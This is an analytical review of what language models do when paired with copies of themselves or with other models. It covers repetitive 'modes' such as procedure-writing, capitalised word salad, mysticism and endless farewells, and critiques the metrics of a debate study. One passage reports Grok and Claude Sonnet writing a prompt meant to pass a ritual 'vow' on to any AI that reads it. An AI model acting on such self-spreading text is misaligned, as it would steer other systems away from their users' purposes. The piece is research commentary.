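Copies of a model that talk to each other without a task can settle into several kinds of mode, including mysticism. GPT 5.2 drafts procedures, Grok 4.1 Fast piles up invented words in capitals, and GPT-4o gives advice on stakeholder meetings. Copies of newer Claude models question each other's sincerity or keep saying goodbye. The February 2026 forum post that described the Growth Contract compares the most models, with a few runs of each. Anthropic's comparison has the most runs, with 200 for each of a few Claude models.

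### Five runs per model

The February post came from work done in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Each model had five 30-turn conversations with a copy of itself, one starting from each of the five open invitations. The published transcripts cover models from about ten developers. The author found that each leading commercial model had its own end state, which was "roughly consistent" across the five invitations.

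Copies of GPT 5.2, from OpenAI, settle into building systems. In the Growth Contract conversation, they revise the document from version 3 to version 3.1 while asking each other for job details that neither has. One copy then picks engineering and proposes four projects, including a better account-recovery page that should cut support requests by 30 per cent. Each copy acts as the assistant and treats the other as the client. Neither has a real need that the work could satisfy, so they can always write another version.

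Conversations between copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast end in what the author calls word salad. The samples mix physics, religion and slang, as in "YOTTOMNI GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS HYPERBIGBANG, GOD-BRO!" and "fractal-echo-twin—sync whispers infinite". A commenter noticed that escalating pornographic content was flagged in an analysis file published with the transcripts, particularly in two of the five Grok conversations. The author replied that this was unusual and mostly specific to Grok. The runs may therefore have escalation in common, while the subject varies.

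Claude Opus 4.5 gets stuck less than the other models, according to the author. In the published example, the first copy says that it has no secret inner life, and the second calls this "a curiously specific denial". They discuss for several turns whether they are being honest or only performing honesty, then agree that they have reached a natural end. Four blank messages follow. One copy then writes that exchanging silence is "just the recursive loop in its final form", and the other agrees that even the silence has become a joke. They then say goodbye again.

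Some models have no clear end state. The author found no single mode in OLMo, an open model family whose training stages are covered in a later section. Its copies talked about various subjects, and some conversations ended in farewells.

Even if a mode appeared in all five of a model's runs, its true frequency could be as low as 48 per cent, by the same 95 per cent interval. "Roughly consistent" is also an impression rather than a count, and the author both read the transcripts and named the patterns. The comparison is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but much weaker evidence of how often a particular model enters a mode, or that it has only one.

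### Changing the topic, the rules and the roles

The author then varied the setup to see whether the modes would persist. The table gives the features visible in the published excerpts.

| Change | Model | What disappeared | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed topic, climbing | GPT 5.2 | Contracts and version numbers | Offers of tailored advice, constant rewording, a loop at the end |
| A system prompt that forbids its usual habits | GPT 5.2 | Code, headings and version numbers | Procedures with options to choose from |
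| Both of these together | GPT 5.2 | The procedures and the loop | Detailed analysis of causes |
| One copy plays a user | Grok 4.1 Fast | Cosmic vocabulary | Capitals and escalating enthusiasm |
| One copy plays a user | Claude Opus 4.5 | Debate about self-awareness | Goodbyes that don't end the conversation |

In the first climbing conversation, both copies of GPT 5.2 open by offering help. One asks what kind of climbing the other does, at what level, and what it would like to improve. The other replies that it doesn't climb and asks almost the same questions. They then discuss why the same grade means different things in different gyms, which a reader of the post called a classic subject among climbers. One copy offers to write a short reply for people arguing about grades. The copies polish this reply until it reads "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale," then send it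 back and forth unchanged.

In this conversation, as in the Growth Contract, the two copies look for a client, invent a product when they can't find one, and keep revising it. The topic affected what they made but not this pattern. The contract kept growing, but the line about grades shrank until there was nothing left to cut. A catalogue that defined the mode as "ever more detailed planning documents" would therefore exclude this run.

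The system prompt in the second variation listed nine prohibitions. GPT 5.2 was not to design protocols or frameworks, number its versions, criticise ideas as an opponent would, write code, or discuss how AI systems think. The prompt also prohibited decision trees, heavy formatting, and talk of calibration or formal verification. It ended with a request for a natural conversation, like one between people. The seed prompt was "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want."

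At first this worked. The copies discussed how people can be busy and still dissatisfied, because full days often lack surprise, risk or intimacy. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to pick two words from a list to describe an imaginary person, so that the first copy could prescribe "one single ten-minute move". At the end, they were agreeing on rules for writing a rough paragraph. The second sentence had to include a concrete noun, the writer could not use words such as "maybe", and the writer had to save the file and walk away once the paragraph contained a claim worth underlining.

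The copies had gone back to designing procedures while following most of the rules about format. A commenter on the post saw this as a disturbance that held the model in a shallower state for about 20 turns before it fell back. But the prohibitions stayed in the context throughout, so this was not a return test. Another possible cause of the drift is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, because it becomes a smaller part of the context. Researchers could check this by repeating the rules every five turns. If the copies then didn't go back to designing procedures, the prompt's loss of influence would be the more likely explanation.

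The author also combined the prohibitions with a request to talk about climbing, and got roughly similar results in three runs. The copies talked about climbing for the whole conversation and became very technical. They discussed how a climber's body swings away from the wall like a barn door, which foothold then slips first, and whether to stop and correct the position or keep moving. A reader's friend who climbs thought the text read like a conversation between people who had read a lot about climbing but never tried it.

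The author considered this typical of GPT 5.2, since the copies diagnosed chains of failures as precisely as they normally design protocols. I find this the least convincing of the results. Climbers themselves discuss what slipped first, and most language models would too if asked to talk about climbing at length. The description of the mode has also become broader with each variation, from versioned documents to procedures to careful reasoning about causes, and the last of these would fit a great deal of text by any capable model.

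Researchers could run a blind test by collecting climbing conversations from GPT 5.2 and another model under the same prohibitions, removing the names, and showing readers pairs with one transcript from each model. Readers would get a prewritten description of GPT 5.2's mode and pick the transcript in each pair that fits it better. With 20 pairs, guessing would give 15 or more correct answers only about 2 per cent of the time. If readers did no better than guessing, the prohibitions and the topic would together have removed the mode, as far as anyone could tell from the text.

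In the last variation, one copy played a user. The author expected this to make the modes less likely, because the conversation would be more like everyday use. Grok 4.1 Fast's conversation did begin that way, with a "user" who was bored at work and wanted help with pivot tables in a spreadsheet, and the other copy gave sensible tips. Several turns later, they were discussing fantasy football, a difficult boss in the video game *Elden Ring*, sausages cooked in beer, and synthesiser music, all in capitals and with growing excitement. By the end, each message was a string of fragments about all four topics, such as "MALENIA LEGEND CROWN ACCEPTED".

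The two Grok conversations share almost no vocabulary, but they escalate in the same way. An embedding that mainly captures meaning would probably put them in different clusters, while a reader would recognise the style at once. A catalogue should therefore define this mode by its form. A usable rule might measure the share of words in capitals and the share of sentences without a verb, and require both to rise over the conversation.

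A conversation between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 also starts with a spreadsheet, then turns into repeated farewells. The copy playing the user says it is going, thanks the assistant, sends a yellow heart, gets a hug emoji in reply, and says this is "actually goodbye". After more thanks and hearts, it writes "the laptop closes". A real user who closed the laptop would send nothing more, but the software prompts the copy for another message, and it writes one. Giving the copy a human role didn't remove the farewell loop, because it still had no way to end the conversation.

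These variations are based on few runs, and there is no published example of the user-role test for GPT 5.2. Such an example would be useful because GPT 5.2 keeps acting as if it were looking for a client. A simulated user would provide that client, and the endless revision might stop once the user was satisfied.

### GPT-4o and its second mode

A reader of the February post repeated the experiment with OpenAI's older GPT-4o and found the results boring. In the published example, the copies discuss how organisations should consult the people affected by a new AI system. One copy turns to education, which it calls "another key sector", and lists six steps, from identifying stakeholders and holding a kickoff meeting to collecting feedback and measuring success. It then offers to cover a different sector. The other copy replies "Certainly!" and repeats the six steps with more detail under each.

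Another reader in the discussion described about 30 self-conversations that started from slightly different open prompts. Most ended in repeated bullet points, usually about AI or another future technology. The report is brief and from memory, but it agrees with the first reader's result and covers more runs than the February post had for any single model in its main comparison.

The reader also described a very different mode in the same model. Some GPT-4o conversations with users had produced "spiral personas", characters who write in a ritual style full of symbols, breath and recursion. The reader connected one of these, called Fi, to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had no persona description and could not see Fi's. In the excerpt, Fi writes "Let stillness be sovereign now." The fresh copy fully adopts the style, answers that stillness "is now the architecture", and ends with a row of alchemical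 symbols and a leaf.

According to the reader, these personas are very hard to produce in a test, but once one is present, the conversation reliably reaches this state. None appeared in the other commenter's 30 or so runs, which suggests that they arise less than about 10 per cent of the time from such openings. If both accounts are right, GPT-4o has at least two modes, and the starting point largely determines which one it reaches. It settles into bullet points after open prompts and into mysticism when its partner already writes like a mystic. An experiment that used only open prompts would therefore record only the bullet points.

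One transcript can't establish how wide the second basin is. Researchers could give fresh copies one, five or ten messages from Fi, then replace Fi with another ordinary copy. If the ritual style continued after that, it would be a mode of GPT-4o. If it faded, the fresh copy may only have been imitating its partner.

### How the Claude models differ

For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic labelled each conversation between copies of the same model by its main topic and how it ended. The comparison covers seven models, according to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of that part of the card. Figures marked "about" in the table are the summary's readings of Anthropic's charts. Dashes mark results that Anthropic gives only in those charts.

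| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness, about 35% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness, – | "Spiritual bliss", 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Emoji exchange, about 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single-emoji exchange, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performance in the exchange, 46% | Single-emoji exchange, 57% |
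| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

With 200 conversations per model, most of these percentages have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in emoji endings could be chance. Consciousness dominates 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations but fewer than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's or Mythos Preview's, a gap too large to be chance.

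How much the subject changed depends on how the conversations are labelled. An opening from Claude Opus 4 includes the question "what kind of consciousness or experience do you have?", and one from Mythos Preview includes "What's your experience like right now?" Anthropic presents the first as an example of interest in consciousness and the second as an example of uncertainty. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* puts about another 30 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations under introspection. If a catalogue had a single entry for talk about what it is like to be an AI, that entry might cover 80 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations.

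The models still differ in attitude. Claude Opus 4 greets its partner with a star and finds the meeting fascinating, while Mythos Preview asks for something other than "the rehearsed answer". In the longest of Anthropic's excerpts, one copy becomes suspicious of its partner's remark about finding uncertainty interesting. It thinks the sentence is too smooth and admits to reaching for such sentences itself. The February transcript of Claude Opus 4.5 contains a similar accusation, and Opus 4.6 most often discusses the performative side of the exchange. Several recent Claude models may therefore have a habit of checking whether a partner is sincere.

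The copies in that excerpt go on to write a sonnet about a function that calls itself. They say it should end on a turtle, which stands for choosing firm ground without having found any. The turtle emoji after their promises to stop therefore refers to the poem, which a label such as "unable to conclude" doesn't capture. Even when a conversation keeps repeating the same form, its content can still depend on what came before.

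Emoji counts are easier to compare than topics because counting requires no judgement. Anthropic found an average of 1,306 emojis per conversation for Opus 4.1, 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 tend to use stars and infinity signs, the 4.5 and 4.6 versions of Opus waves and thumbs-up, and Mythos Preview handshakes, water and seedlings.

Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2 emoji per conversation, or only about 40 across all 200. If an emoji exchange must last at least ten messages, at most about four of those conversations can have ended in one. Its successor, Opus 4.6, ended 57 per cent of its conversations that way. A mode can thus go from almost absent to dominant between neighbouring versions, so results for one version shouldn't be applied to the next. They may not apply to another setup either. In the February run with a copy playing a user, for example, Opus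 4.5 sent one yellow heart after another.

Neither the topics nor the endings measure stability. A topic can dominate a conversation without lasting to the end, and the behaviour seen at turn 30 may have begun at turn 12 or turn 29. Anthropic also examined how long the conversations stayed substantive before they turned into repetition or noise. This is closer to a dwell time, but the card reports no figures for it. The card reports topics and endings separately. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations were mainly about uncertainty and 55 per cent ended in circular talk, so anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent could have done both. A table of endings for each topic would show whether some topics lead to circular talk more often than others.

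There are also anecdotes about how older models responded to repeated "hi" messages, as in Anthropic's test. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became irritated, warned that it would stop replying, and then sent only "[No response]". Claude Opus 3 treated the messages as a meditative ritual, Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. These were one-off tests, so they can't establish how any of the models usually behaves. Still, Opus 4 is the model known for the bliss state, and it answered with trivia. Thirty or more turns with a monotonous partner may not be enough to produce mysticism, which seems to need a partner who joins in.

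### Farewell loops and other shared modes

The farewell loop appears in models from different developers. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes it in pairs of Claude instances that started from a plain greeting. Claude Opus 4.5 fell into it in the February runs, and OLMo did too. In the OLMo example, one copy hopes that "the harbor of our conversation" will stay calm and wishes its partner peaceful tides. The partner praises the farewell and hopes that the harbour will remain a beacon of warmth, with gentle winds. The first copy then mentions the calm harbour again. Each message rewords the goodbye slightly without adding anything to it.

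The setup can explain much of this without assuming that the models wish to stay. A polite reply to a farewell is another farewell, so an assistant that always answers courteously will keep saying goodbye as long as the software keeps prompting it. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversations, they did so early, which fits this explanation.

Models differ in what they do inside the loop. OLMo rewrites the same blessing, Mythos Preview discusses its failure to stop, and several Claude models shorten their messages to a single emoji. Opus 4.5 went from farewells to blank messages, then to a joke about the blanks, then back to farewells. If this sequence repeated, it would be a limit cycle with several steps, but the published excerpt contains only one round.

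The last sentence of each message probably affects which kind of loop forms. GPT-4o ends its advice by offering to cover another sector, and GPT 5.2 ends by asking for missing details, so the next message continues the work. Claude's replies in the excerpts tend to close with thanks or reassurance, which invite the same in return. Researchers could test this by deleting the final sentence from every message before passing it on. If GPT 5.2 then began to say goodbye, or the Claude copies found new subjects, that would show that the last sentence has a large effect on the loop.

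Repetition is also widespread. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* reports that uninstructed conversations between two models usually become a loop in which they elaborate on one thing, often in increasingly grandiose language. Most of the examples here fit the description of a loop, but fewer show the grandiose language. GPT-4o's lists get longer without becoming grander, and GPT 5.2's remarks about climbing grades get shorter and plainer. Some models seem to add grandeur to a loop, so a catalogue should record it separately from the repetition.

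Another pattern may be limited to pairs that know or suspect what they are. In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, the two Claudes sometimes argued about which of them was the real Claude. At other times, they worked out that a program was connecting them and started greeting the human operator behind it. Both behaviours depend on what the messages reveal about the setup, such as that the speakers share a name, so a different system prompt is more likely to stop them than to stop a farewell loop.

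### Modes that belong to one model

A mode is specific to a model only if other models rarely reach it under the same conditions. Grok's shouted compounds are the clearest candidate in the February runs, because the style continued after the subject changed completely and nothing in the excerpts from other models resembles it. GPT 5.2's procedures are less distinctive, because GPT-4o also breaks subjects into steps and offers to continue, although it doesn't number its versions. This pattern could be specific to OpenAI's models, or it could be common to assistants in general and weakened in Claude by training.

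GPT 5.2 and Claude differ more sharply in what they do with invented tasks. Anthropic observed that some Claude pairs begin by setting themselves a small task or question but drop it within a few turns. They then try to end the conversation or drift into loops with no apparent purpose. GPT 5.2 also invents a task, but keeps working on it until the turn limit. If someone left agents running without clear instructions, Claude pairs like these would waste money on empty messages, while GPT 5.2 would produce many documents that nobody had asked for.

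Such differences do not necessarily reflect preferences. One reader of the February post suggested that GPT 5.2 may like engineering, since in self-interaction only the model decides where the conversation goes. Another reader compared this to someone who is already full but finishes a bowl of crisps, each one leading to the next, and who would have stopped after a moment's thought. Similarly, every message in a Growth Contract conversation can be a reasonable response to the last one without the model preferring a fifteenth draft to anything else.

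In its own comparison, Anthropic describes the models as having distinct "personalities", but considers it unclear whether these are personalities in a meaningful sense or stylistic tendencies from training. The models' choices would be better evidence of their preferences than transcripts. Halfway through a conversation, researchers could offer each copy a few options, such as continuing, changing the subject or stopping, and shuffle their order between runs. If GPT 5.2 usually chose to stop, its long series of drafts would look more like a habit than a preference.

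## What happens when different models are paired

In a mixed pairing, the two models could settle into either one's usual mode, a blend of both, or something neither produces when talking to a copy of itself. Only a few transcripts of open-ended mixed conversations have been published. Most of the measurements come from Ko and Geiping, who compared mixed debates with debates between copies of the same model.

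### Grok and Claude Sonnet

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes a conversation in which Grok 4.1 Fast was expected to drive Claude Sonnet 4.5 "insane", but the two seemed to enjoy each other's company. Sonnet offered a vow of honesty and asked Grok to describe a colour that nobody had seen. Grok named it "synchroil", from "sync" and "roil". Several turns later, they had written a five-clause covenant to honour the colour, performed a "rite of encoding", and composed a prompt to pass the vow on to any AI that read it.

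Sonnet then wrote that the two models were only repeating and amplifying their own outputs, and suggested that they stop. The author comments that Grok didn't care, but in its published reply Grok accepted Sonnet's point and agreed to stop, still using the same ritual language. The software kept prompting them for replies, and the conversation shrank to black squares, a wave emoji and the words "Synchroil rests."

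Parts of this resemble what the models do with their own copies. Grok often invents compound words, and Claude Opus 4.5 also remarked that it was in a loop but didn't get out of it. The covenant may come from Sonnet or from the combination of the two models. Researchers would need several runs of this pair, and of Sonnet with its own copy, to find out.

Mixed pairs may also repeat themselves less. In the reader's compression test of the post's transcripts, all six mixed pairings had compression ratios below 4, while most leading models had ratios of 9 to 15 when paired with copies of themselves, though duplicated text in the files may exaggerate the gap. *CORE* (2025), which studied cooperative, competitive and neutral conversations, similarly found that models talking to themselves generally used a less varied vocabulary and added new words more slowly than models in mixed conversations.

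### Ko and Geiping's debates

Ko and Geiping tested whether one model draws another towards its own habits by having pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics from ProCon.org, including the death penalty, school uniforms and *Pokémon GO*. One model's system prompt said that it "intrinsically" believed the supporting view, and the other's said the same of the opposing view. Each debate opened with a neutral remark that mentioned arguments on both sides, and the models then debated for 20 turns.

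Each model first debated its own copy under these rules, which shows where it tends to end up without a different partner. Ko and Geiping then ran 17 mixed pairings, including Grok 4.1 with Qwen 3.5 in both orders, so there are 16 distinct pairs. A model's endpoint on a topic is the embedding of its final reply, minus the average embedding for that topic.

For influence to be measurable, models need different endpoints in self-interaction. Ko and Geiping tested this with a basin separation score:

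separation = average squared distance to the nearest rival's endpoints / average squared distance from the model's endpoints to their own centre

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as evidence of separation, but the formula guarantees this result because the score always equals 1 plus a simpler ratio, which measures the rival's distance from the model's centre. That ratio was below 1 for four of the eight models, so their regions have different centres but overlap a great deal. The general pattern of model-specific regions held up in three checks, which used neutral roles, three random seeds for some settings, and a second embedding model.

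### Measuring who moves towards whom

Ko and Geiping use four measures. The self-interaction endpoints are *a* and *b*, and the endpoints in the mixed debate are *a′* and *b′*. The line from *a* to *b* is the axis.

- Pair contraction is how much closer the two models end up: 1 − |*a′* − *b′*| / |*a* − *b*|.
- Partnerward pull is how far a model moves along the axis towards its partner, as a fraction of the distance between *a* and *b*. For model A, it is (*a′* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|².
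- Dominance is the pull on the partner minus the pull on the model itself.
- Off-axis drift is how far a model moves sideways from the axis, again as a fraction of the distance between *a* and *b*.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. Model A ends at (0, 0) when it debates a copy of itself, and model B ends at (10, 0) when it does the same. When A and B debate each other, A ends at (3, 4) and B ends at (8, 2).

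| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pull on A | 3 / 10 | 0.3 |
| Pull on B | 2 / 10 | 0.2 |
| A's dominance over B | 0.2 − 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Pair contraction | 1 − √(5² + 2²) / 10 | 46% |
| A's off-axis drift | 4 / 10 | 0.4 |
| B's off-axis drift | 2 / 10 | 0.2 |

A's dominance is negative because A moved further towards B than B moved towards A. If neither model had drifted sideways, contraction would have been 50 per cent, the sum of the two pulls. If B had ended at (8, −2), on the other side of the axis, contraction would have been only 22 per cent, with the same pulls, dominance and drift sizes. So two models can both move towards each other's usual behaviour and still end up far apart.

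### Which models moved most

On average, the models ended 23.6 per cent closer to each other in mixed debates than in self-interaction. The effect was strongest for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, which ended 68 per cent closer. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended 1.3 per cent further apart, or about 13 per cent further apart when measured with the second embedding model.

The table gives each model's average over its partners. The last column is the spread of its endpoints across topics in self-interaction.

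| Model | Distinct partners | Pull | Off-axis drift | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron | 5 | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.375 |
| Gemini Flash | 5 | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.072 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.138 |
| Claude Haiku | 5 | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.300 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, and its partners mostly moved towards it. Its dominance was about 0.5 over Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, and 0.26 over Grok. Over Qwen it was only 0.04 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.18), so the evidence doesn't support Ko and Geiping's statement that Haiku dominates all its partners. But Haiku had the strongest influence on its partners under all four of their methods for calculating influence. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but its only partner was from the same developer,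 so it's unclear whether it would move as much with others.

Off-axis drift averaged 0.817. A typical model therefore moved sideways by about four-fifths of the distance between the two self-interaction endpoints, so the outcome was not a simple average of the two. Little of this drift can be attributed to new behaviour that only the pair produces, like the covenant that Sonnet and Grok wrote, because a change of topic moves a model off the axis almost as far as a change of partner does. When Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed endpoint with the same model's self-interaction endpoint on a *different topic*, the drift was still 0.752.

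The results also depend on when the endpoints are averaged. When Ko and Geiping averaged them over all topics before comparing them, contraction rose to 44 per cent, and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They base their conclusions on comparisons within each topic, because averaging first cancels out some of the sideways movement.

### Meta-commentary and flattery

Ko and Geiping had an LLM judge, GPT-OSS-20B, score each message for a range of traits, because distances between embeddings don't show which habits one model picks up from another. They then compared each model's scores when paired with a given partner to its scores when paired with itself.

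Claude Haiku had the highest score for meta-commentary, which means remarks about the conversation itself. It scored 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1 when paired with itself, and the next model, Qwen, scored 0.116. When other models debated Haiku, their meta-commentary scores rose by 0.15 on average. No other model raised its partners' scores by more than 0.04. Flattery scores rose instead when models debated Gemini Flash Lite (by 0.12), Qwen (0.10) or GPT-4o mini (0.08).

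In one conversation, Haiku and Gemini Flash Lite debated whether schools should ban phones. After they agreed, Haiku asked whether they had "actually stress-tested this consensus" or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. Haiku later described a repeating pattern in which Gemini took a position, Haiku complicated it, Gemini absorbed the complication, and the discussion became more abstract. Gemini accepted that description as well.

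Gemini may have taken on Haiku's habit here, or it may have been warmly agreeing with whatever its partner had just said, as it usually does. If researchers replaced Haiku with a copy of Gemini halfway through, they could see whether the meta-commentary continued without Haiku.

The flattery example is less convincing. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite debated school uniforms until they were exchanging only compliments and thanks. Ko and Geiping present this as flattery that Gemini induced, but the two models have almost the same average flattery score (0.516 and 0.518). Either model might have done the same when paired with a copy of itself.

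Some of the habits that spread are superficial. Models paired with Haiku used more bold type, mentioned being an AI more often, and wrote more about ending the conversation. Gemini became more appreciative when talking to Qwen, so no single model leads in every respect.

### Opinions did not follow the same pattern

After every turn, each model rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the whole conversation in its context. When both copies of a model had neutral roles, the ratings settled at different levels for different models. Grok was more supportive of the proposals, while Haiku's ratings stayed below the midpoint.

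In mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral from either side. In some cases, a GPT model with the opposing role became more supportive. Grok kept an extreme position throughout. Its replies as supporter and opponent became similar in the embeddings even though its ratings stayed far apart, so similar embeddings don't necessarily mean agreement. The ratings may understate how much the models conceded, because the system prompt that stated each model's beliefs was still in the context.

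### Movement without influence

The pull measure has a problem that Ko and Geiping's checks don't address. A model's endpoint varies from run to run, and this alone can look like movement towards the partner. Suppose A's self-interaction on some topic happens to end unusually far from B's endpoint. A's next run will probably end closer to B, whoever its partner is. If the partner has no influence at all, the expected pull on A is roughly

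V_A / (V_A + V_B + D²)

where V_A and V_B are the run-to-run variances of the two models' endpoints and D is the distance between their centres. In the extreme case, A and B are the same model under two names, so D is 0 and the variances are equal. The expected pull is then 0.5, the off-axis drift about 0.87 and the contraction about 0. In the real debates, the average pull was about 0.46 and the average drift 0.82, which are uncomfortably close to those values.

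Under this formula, the model with more variable endpoints will seem to give way to the other. Ko and Geiping don't give a figure for run-to-run variance, but the spread across topics is a rough substitute. Based on that spread, and with GPT-4.1 nano left out, random variation alone would produce the first ranking below, from most to least dominant. The second ranking fits the dominance scores of all 15 pairs.

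1. By spread: Gemini Flash, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku, Grok, Nemotron.
2. By dominance: Claude Haiku, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash, Grok, Nemotron.

The rankings are identical except that Haiku and Gemini Flash swap places. Haiku's endpoints vary about four times as much as Gemini's, yet Gemini moved towards Haiku rather than the reverse, so Haiku's influence is hard to explain by chance. The order of the other models, and GPT-4.1 nano's apparent tendency to move towards its partner, may largely reflect how variable their endpoints are. Ko and Geiping could test this by running each self-interaction twice and measuring the "pull" between the two runs.

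Random variation would not produce the 23.6 per cent contraction, but a shared conversation might. In a mixed debate, both final replies come from the same discussion, whereas the two self-interaction endpoints come from separate ones. If one debate about school uniforms turns to cost and another to self-expression, replies within each debate will be more alike than replies across them, even if neither model's behaviour has changed. Subtracting the average for "school uniforms" doesn't remove these differences between debates. A fairer test would run each mixed pairing twice and compare model A's endpoint in one run with model B's in the other. Any contraction that remained would be better evidence that the models had changed each other's behaviour.

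### A mode or a writing style

Even clearly separate endpoints wouldn't prove that models have different modes, because each model may write in its own way throughout. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that trained classifiers can identify which model wrote a text, and do so almost as well after another model has paraphrased it. Accuracy drops sharply when the classifiers see only a summary, but stays well above chance. Models thus differ in what they include as well as in their wording, and these differences can appear in a single answer.

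Ko and Geiping point out that the self-interactions start in a shared region and separate over time, which a constant style would not explain. But six of the eight models have exactly the same spread across topics at turn 1 (0.3132). Replies from six different models are unlikely to match to four decimal places, so turn 1 is probably the opening remark, which was the same for every model. If so, the models' first replies might already have been far apart. Researchers could settle this by calculating the separation after each model's first reply and again after its last.

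The trait scores are better evidence of change during a conversation. Haiku's meta-commentary score rose from 0.07 in the first three turns to 0.48 in the last three. GPT-4o mini's score for purely social content, such as thanks and pleasantries, rose from 0.02 to 0.51. Both models behaved differently by the end, as the idea of a mode requires. One reader of the February post noticed that whole conversations, not only their endings, looked alike across seed prompts, and suggested that "model personality and preferences" might be a better description than attractors. Personality could explain why a model tends toward a particular behaviour, but not when that behaviour will begin or how long it will last.

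### Twenty turns and mostly small models

Some models had not settled by turn 20. Among the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns levelled off at 0.67 to 0.85. For Grok and Claude, it had risen slowly from 0.13 to only about 0.2. Conversations were also still moving away from their original topic. The behaviour at turn 20 may therefore be a stable mode for GPT-4o mini but only a stage on the way to one for Claude.

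In only ten turns, one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from "You're making me refine my position" to "Stillness shared" and then "Here.", even though the system prompt had told both copies to keep contributing well-reasoned opinions. This suggests that a debate format doesn't reliably prevent the near-silent endings seen in open conversation, at least for this model.

Researchers could also use mixed pairings to test whether a model returns to its usual region after talking with a different model. They could let Gemini talk with Haiku for 20 turns, then replace Haiku with a second copy of Gemini and count how many turns the two copies take to return to Gemini's usual region, if they return at all. For comparison, they would need Gemini conversations that never involved Haiku and others in which Haiku remained.

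The debates mostly involved small, inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini Flash and a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters. Opus 4.5 was paired only with itself, so the evidence for Claude's influence on other models comes entirely from Haiku. Larger Claude models may not have the same effect, given how much even neighbouring versions of Opus differ. In the abstract on the ICML conference site, Ko and Geiping call these regimes "governed more by model identity than by topic". That claim is therefore too general for results from a single kind of debate.

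The six mixed pairings in the February post include larger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT 5.2. The post has transcripts of every model involved talking to itself, so anyone could calculate pull and contraction for these open conversations. But the author ran few seeds, so they would need to run each pairing again to separate one model's influence from ordinary variation between runs.

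## Looking for the same modes in agents, forums and conversations with people

Language models mostly answer people or carry out jobs with tools, so a mode found in conversations between two chatbots matters more to developers and users if it also appears in those settings. The evidence covers agents without a task, a social network for agents, and one developer's audits and monitoring of real use. For some models, broad tendencies such as building things or discussing consciousness seem to carry over across settings. There is much less evidence that particular ways of ending a conversation carry over.

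### Testing a mode in a new setting

Researchers should define a mode in the setting where they found it, then apply that definition unchanged in new settings. Otherwise they tend to widen the definition until something fits. "Spiritual bliss" could become "spiritual language", then "discussion of consciousness", then "strong positive emotion", and each step would raise the number of matches without any change in the model.

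Some definitions won't transfer unchanged. A rule that requires both speakers to say goodbye can't apply to an agent working alone. For conversations with people, researchers could count only the model's messages, but they would then have to count the original self-interactions again in the same way.

These comparisons also need a baseline from other models. Suppose a model enters a farewell loop in 23 per cent of its self-interactions and 3 per cent of its customer-service chats. If the customer-service rate for other models is also 3 per cent, the rule for detecting the loop is probably picking up ordinary politeness. If their rate is 0.5 per cent, the model is six times as likely as they are to enter the loop, and the mode has probably carried over in a weaker form. The conversations compared should also be similar in length.

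A mode can appear both when models talk to copies of themselves and in a new setting without one predicting the other. If self-interaction does predict behaviour elsewhere, the models that enter a mode most often with their copies should also enter it most often in the new setting. Even five models can provide a useful test, because two unrelated rankings of five would match exactly only once in 120 times.

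### Agents with tools but no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the conversation partner. He ran models as agents in a loop based on ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning in text and calling tools. A ReAct agent normally stops when it finishes its task. Szeider's agents had no task, so the software restarted them after every final reply. Each new cycle began with the full history of messages and thoughts, and the last reply served as a private note from the model to itself.

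The agents could write, read, search and delete entries in a database that lasted across cycles. They could also message a human operator, who could reply but not start a conversation. They could not run code. The software notified an agent if its reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next, though this rarely happened in runs of this length. The system prompt allowed the model to do what it wanted, but also described it as "designed for continuous exploration", which discourages doing nothing.

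Szeider gave each of six models three runs of ten cycles and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents built projects, some ran experiments on their own workings, and some philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Built projects | Experimented on themselves | Philosophised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
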